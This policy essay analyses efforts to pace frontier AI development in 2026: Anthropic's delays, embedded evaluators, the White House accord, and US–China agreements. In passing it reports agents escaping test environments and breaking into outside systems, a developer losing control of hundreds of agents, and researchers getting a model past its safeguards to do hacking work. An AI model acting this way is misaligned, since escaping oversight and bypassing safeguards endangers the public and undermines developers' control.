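Embedded evaluators are the most advanced part of the plan. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, and in November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it. Outsiders could not have measured that from released models alone, and rivals need this kind of information before they can agree to limit the speed of AI development.

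But the evaluators don't have everything Amodei promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but says the evaluators lack full employee-like access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Competition thus limits outside evaluation, even though it delays developers less than any other form of restraint.

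Karpf doubts that the evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in banks and regulators can impose large fines, whereas a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them may soon apply to join the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. A law that required evaluators and gave them secure funding would answer much of this objection, and Amodei now supports such a law.

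### The November measures

Amodei described further steps by Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

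Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would offset part of the delay.

Under the other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

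Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that once AI can fully improve itself, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. The total delay over those six generations would then be at most:

- under Anthropic's voluntary rule, 6 × 14 = 84 days, or about three months
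- under the proposed law, 6 × 60 to 6 × 90 days, or about 12 to 18 months

By this estimate, the law might provide the extra year that Amodei said researchers needed, but Anthropic's own rule would not. The real delays would be shorter, because the company could keep doing research with the previous model while it waited.

The postponed training run is a larger concession. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-week delay equals about 0.4 of a doubling. If the whole delay reached Anthropic's products, a rival that had been level would have models that could complete tasks about 1.3 times as long (2^0.4). China is several months behind, so the delay would take up a small part of the American lead. OpenAI and Google are much closer to Anthropic, so most of the competitive risk comes from them.

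Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knew the original date. Anthropic had mentioned the delay as a risk to investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the delay was probably real. The prospectus said the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft, a narrower reason than the essay gave.

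OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limits could loosen over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It had recently published its own perplexity figures to encourage other developers to publish theirs. Publishing the figures gave rivals useful information, but OpenAI did not say it would stop at a threshold if its rivals did not.

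The main commitments and proposals stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assists a safer project that is close to AGI | Promised in 2018, missing from the 2026 principles | OpenAI's opinion of the project |
| Anthropic pauses if it can't make its models safe | No longer promised unconditionally | A substantial lead over rivals |
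| OpenAI pauses some training | Done in August and September | No stated condition about rivals |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators | Begun, with less access than promised | The companies' continued consent |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | Under way until at least January | Anthropic's view of its own progress on safety |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for capability research | Promised as an experiment | No stated condition about rivals |
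| All American frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days | Proposed | A new law |
| Developers in democracies limit their pace | Under discussion | Rivals' agreement and government support |
| The United States and China limit their pace | Proposed | Verification and a continued American lead |

The measures that companies took alone either lasted for weeks or didn't slow them down. Every measure that might slow AI by many months depends on what rivals do, a law, or a lead over competitors, as we would expect from premises 4 and 5. Anthropic made an earlier pledge to slow down, but it applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches describes it as a pledge the company would never have to keep.

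### A follower gives up some capability

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. It did so despite trailing the American leaders, which should give it less freedom to hold back. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, October 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 of the 57.5 percentage points it could have gained, or about a sixth.

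This kind of restraint suits an open-weight developer because users can undo a model's training to refuse requests more easily than they can restore knowledge it never acquired. The loss was confined to one ability, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in early December, so Moonshot gave up little of what most customers pay for.

Moonshot's motives are less clear. It may have wanted to avoid trouble with the Chinese or American government, since China had proposed its export controls on AI a week before the release and American agencies had recently tested the previous model's hacking ability. Moonshot accepted a measurable loss in an ability where it was already behind. But it did not slow down, and a model that scores 81% may still be quite dangerous.

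### Why a leader would ask for a slowdown

The simplest explanation for the September appeals is that the people who made them were alarmed. They had just seen one developer lose control of hundreds of agents, and some of their own researchers were warning of human extinction. Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, which would be odd if the appeals were only meant to attract investors.

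Another explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI had enough of a lead to slow down. Alberto thought Amodei's concerns need not threaten Western dominance because China was too far behind. Anthropic's behaviour earlier in the year fits this explanation. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

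A more cynical view is that the leaders wanted to protect their position. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and rules that demanded extensive testing would suit companies that already do it. Experts told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to want public favour and a say in their own rules (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also drew attention away from present harms such as military uses of AI. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, and said that he "is not worried enough to delay going public."

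The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. AI stocks fell after the September essay, which suggests that investors took a slowdown seriously and disliked it. Anthropic's own shares rose by 7% to 8% on the morning of the November essay, but a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay.

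These explanations can all be true of the same person. An executive can fear a catastrophe, notice that a company with a lead can be cautious without falling behind, and prefer the kind of caution that hurts rivals most. The cynical explanation fits Anthropic's proposals for legislation better than it fits the company's delays, since a delay gives smaller competitors time to catch up.

### The case against Anthropic, and its defence

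On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement titled *MisAnthropic*. It said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused the company of using its reputation for safety to gain power. The Center objected to the February change of policy and to Anthropic's pursuit of AI that improves itself. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that Anthropic had described such self-improvement in its filing for the share sale as a "virtuous cycle", in which each Claude helps to build the next. The Center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York that it claimed to support in principle.

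The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI to advance faster. A few, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have ties to other AI companies. Their agreement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but they may not agree on what it should do instead.

Amodei had answered many of the same charges in an October reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists the costly choices Amodei cited, including the delay of Mythos, strict filters against biological weapons, the dispute with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies and support for California's AI safety law. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety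 from second place". Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples cost the company a good deal, but thinks other considerations compelled several of the choices.

Amodei defends the strategy itself as a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says this means showing that careful practices are possible and pushing rivals to copy them, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. OpenAI, for example, decided to admit evaluators within a day of when Anthropic did. If rivals copy Anthropic because it leads, though, they may also copy its spending on faster research and its decision to drop a promise to pause. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it.

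### Rivalry and other causes

Competition was fierce throughout 2026, but the companies loosened their commitments in February and April, then held back from August onwards, so competition alone can't explain both changes. The Hugging Face break-in, faster progress in AI and public alarm probably explain much of the later restraint, while a shortage of chips and a coming share sale may have influenced how and when the companies acted.

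The best evidence that rivalry matters is that Anthropic made its old promise conditional on having a lead, and OpenAI made its safeguards depend on what others release. A company that was simply tired of safety work could have dropped these promises without mentioning rivals. But "our rivals would do it anyway" is a convenient excuse, and nobody can observe how either company would behave without competitors. The public record is also incomplete, because companies announce their pauses but have no reason to announce that they shortened a safety test to meet a launch date.

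In its November statement, OpenAI came close to describing premise 5 from its own experience. It wrote that it increasingly had to make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", though it had still paused in September.

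## What governments have done

A government can order every developer in its territory to slow down at the same time, while OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down only themselves. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had given such an order, but both had tightened their control over AI and begun to make small agreements with each other.

### How Washington tests and withdraws models

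On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a framework through which AI companies could voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explains that officials would get access up to 30 days early, and that the order did not require a licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department took the much more drastic step of ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to do hacking-related work it should have refused. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so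 it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back 19 days after the order.

Many experts doubted that the flaw justified the order. Anthropic said other models on the market could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* cites one of the critics, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who said this kind of information helps defenders far more than attackers. A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

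To get the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. By then the government was also holding up OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported in late June. The administration had still not published its testing framework in October, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A company therefore can't know in advance which tests its model has to pass.

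These measures mostly control who may use a finished model and when, not how fast a company builds the next one. A 30-day wait delays only sales, and the developer can use the model in its own research in the meantime. If the wait also delayed development, it would set the company back by about a quarter of a doubling in task length, as measured by METR. Keeping Mythos 5 from foreigners also suits a government that wants to protect a lead.

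The June order also involved some restraint. The government kept one of the country's best models off the market for almost three weeks, at a cost to a leading American company, over a danger that many experts thought minor. A government that valued speed above all else would be unlikely to do that. The episode also showed that the government can stop a release within hours, so a future president who wanted a slowdown would already have some of the means to impose one.

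### An accord with no speed limit

In September Trump rejected the companies' calls for a slower pace. On the 24th, before meeting President Xi in Washington, he wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (WVIA, *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions*, 2026). The Department of Justice (DOJ) mostly acts after someone has broken the law, so it may deter ordinary carelessness but can't undo a catastrophe.

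Five days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six company leaders. Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg signed for Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Google sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI its president, Greg Brockman. The sixth was Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies building frontier models should have:

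1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

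None of this limits the speed of development or defines a level of danger at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose its own. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signers' statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Such a law would also cover companies that haven't signed. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, whose companies develop their own models, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

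The accord fits the argument for racing quite well. A president determined to stay ahead was willing to endorse inspection, a form of restraint that delays a leader only slightly. The companies also had immediate reasons to accept the accord's clause on hacking, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

### Beijing's answer to the pacing proposal

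A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed Amodei's pacing proposal as unfair and as an attempt to hold back Chinese competition. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that *China Daily*, a state-run newspaper, responded by accusing the American companies of trying to "blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The newspaper also objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global."

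The complaint about China is partly correct, because Amodei openly wants chip controls that would keep the country behind. But slowing American frontier development would by itself make it easier for a follower to catch up. Beijing's objection therefore makes more sense as a response to the chip controls than to pacing, and Beijing might have reacted differently to a proposal without them.

Chinese officials have voiced some of the same fears as Amodei. The Standardization Administration of China, working with the country's internet regulator, has warned that AI may develop beyond human control and needs monitoring. Xi told Trump in September that their countries should keep the development of AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* interpreted this as a sign that Xi, unlike Trump, was somewhat open to limits. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for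 continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi made a similar appeal when the two met again in Shenzhen in November.

Xi did not mention the speed of development in either remark. China's government, which censors its internet, also has reasons to want AI under control apart from any concern about catastrophe. Trump claimed in September that leaving AI exactly where it was "is China's position also", and he was roughly right about speed. Both governments had rejected a slowdown within two weeks of Amodei's essay.

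### Whether China is racing to AGI

Americans who argue for racing usually assume that China is trying to reach AGI first, and some evidence supports this. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and state-led funds worth hundreds of billions now back the industry. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said for years that the company's goal is AGI.

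Other evidence suggests that the Chinese government cares more about putting AI to use than about sprinting to superintelligence. It aims for AI to permeate 90% of the country's key industrial sectors by 2030. That goal is more in line with Jeffrey Ding's view that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology widely.

Chinese companies also give away many of their best models. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a report that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, a larger share than American models. A government that expected the first AGI to bring world domination would probably try to keep its companies' best work secret. But free models are also a good way for a follower to win users from richer rivals.

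Another possible explanation for all this is that China doesn't have enough advanced chips to race. A country in that position would do well to spread existing AI through its factories, whatever it hoped to do later.

The strongest evidence against a race is therefore that Beijing turned chips away. It limited imports of Nvidia's H200 while about 600,000 of them waited in Hong Kong. Each can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second. If a company had taken a tenth of them and run them at 40% of that speed, it could have repeated China's largest training runs, of about 2 × 10^25 calculations, in

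2 × 10^25 / (60,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 830,000 seconds, or about ten days

Bessent attributes China's low orders of American chips to its effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Refusing good chips now for the sake of better Chinese ones later makes sense if Beijing expects a long contest in which dependence on an American supplier is the greater danger. It would have little reason to refuse them if it thought the race would be over in two or three years.

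Chinese companies may be racing even if their government isn't. They appear to want the best American hardware, and the government could decide to put its money and chips behind one of them. American officials who prepare for that possibility aren't being unreasonable, but much of what they say describes it as already happening.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have made a few agreements about AI despite their rivalry. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on this with official talks about other military uses of AI. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue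 on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The White House's summary of Xi's state visit in September, much of which is reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. After the November meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

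| Date | What they agreed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| May 2026 | The two governments will hold talks on AI | What the talks would cover |
| September 2026 | A dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
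| November 2026 | Humans take part in decisions on major military actions, by Bessent's account | What counts as major, and how either side could check |

An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. After the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, American AI agents could plausibly get into a Chinese power grid without anyone having ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how one government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. The channel would help only if the other side believed the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway AI. To be convincing, a government might have to hand over technical records that it would rather keep secret.

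Crisis communication between governments works only if both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined.

The promise of human control over military decisions is hard to keep. Requiring a human to approve each step slows a weapon down, so an army that dropped the requirement might gain an advantage in a fast battle. A software update could also make a supervised drone autonomous, and inspectors examining the drone would see no difference. The promise still has some value for nuclear weapons and other decisions that both governments would want time to consider.

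Kumari describes Amodei's list of possible agreements, which runs from bans on a few dangerous uses, through tests for acute risks and a global standards body, to limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. The agreements so far are at the easy end of that list. They were probably possible because neither country gives up any progress in AI by keeping them or would gain a lasting lead by breaking them.

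The talks could lead to something more substantial. Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. If American and Chinese officials used similar tests, they could at least agree on whether a particular model was dangerous, which they would have to do before agreeing on a limit. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, sees reason to be patient because easier deals, such as those on farm trade, could build trust between the two governments.

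The US and Chinese governments' accounts of their agreements don't always match. The White House said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry's statement about the same summit still used "AI". Around that time, Trump was also saying he would not work with China on AI. He may have meant sharing technology, which neither the dialogue nor the incident channel requires.

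### The Paris Call

Other countries have sought a wider agreement. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

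The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta had accepted outside auditors in the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they probably do not object to outside testing as such. Without them, an alert system under the Paris Call would miss two of the largest American developers and every Chinese company that followed its government's lead.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had been more willing to sign such documents in the past. Both joined the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a mild statement at a summit in Paris, though China signed it. Premise 4 suggests that states would become less willing to cooperate as AI became more powerful. The American record fits this, but the change of president between the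 two summits may explain the refusal better. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed global regulation of AI.

### How far talk creates the race

Some researchers think that governments and companies partly create the race by talking about it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), an early version of this criticism by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that the language of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes countries feel insecure and makes it harder for them to discuss shared risks. If that language started a real race, developers might cut corners on safety and the risk of conflict would rise. If somebody won, power could end up in very few hands. The paper suggested describing AI as a shared project for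 the common good instead.

In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy wrongly warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was well ahead but still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since worked on a study of how American companies used the China argument, summarised in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018, when senators questioned Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he told them that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make the United States fall behind China. The investor Marc Andreessen later made the same argument in an essay opposing AI safety rules. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and later a co-author of the MAIM proposal, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the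 AI War."

Several of these people had money at stake. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, a software company whose chief executive has given similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

Companies spread the idea, but Transformer also traces some of it to researchers worried about AGI, who argued during the Biden administration that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of controlling AI through chips partly to people working on AI alignment. If these accounts are right, people who wanted to make AI safer helped make the case for a race that makes safety harder. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid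 for some of this work, so it has less reason than most to exaggerate these researchers' role.

The China argument can be true even if companies profit from making it. China published its plan to lead the world in AI before most of this lobbying took place. The American and Chinese presidents would have no reason to discuss AI in military decisions if neither country meant to use it in war. American policy has also often hurt American companies. The chip controls of October 2022 cost Nvidia sales in one of its largest markets, so corporate lobbying can't be the whole explanation for them. Transformer accepts that some of the people who make the China argument sincerely believe it.

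It is also hard to measure how much the talk has changed what governments do. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure was still only about 0.2% of the $842 billion the Pentagon requested for that year. Officials would presumably have asked for more if they thought AI would decide the country's survival.

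Talk of an AI race with China has probably affected regulation more than military spending. A company that wants to avoid a safety law only has to persuade legislators that the law might help China, and legislators can't easily check whether it would.

### Whether Washington could slow down

Bessent still says that American developers must keep their lead, but he now argues that it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks about AI with China. This resembles Amodei's argument that a country with a comfortable lead can be cautious. But Trump has also cited the lead as a reason not to cooperate, so a bigger lead might not change his mind. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable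 future.

*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, written after the White House published its 2025 plan for winning the AI race, argues that most of Washington's talk of a race concerns technological leadership in general. On this view, American officials do not yet see AGI as a struggle for survival, and other concerns still influence policy. Trump's willingness to sell H200 chips to China for a 25% tariff supports this, because a government that believed nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead would not sell it chips that would help it do so.

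The Atlantic Council wants Congress to write a clear public process for restricting models, because a president can undo executive measures as easily as issue them. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. This risk of reversal also weakens any American promise to China. A limit passed by Congress would be harder to drop and therefore easier to believe. But Congress would have to pass it despite objections from companies that warn about China, and probably from the president too.
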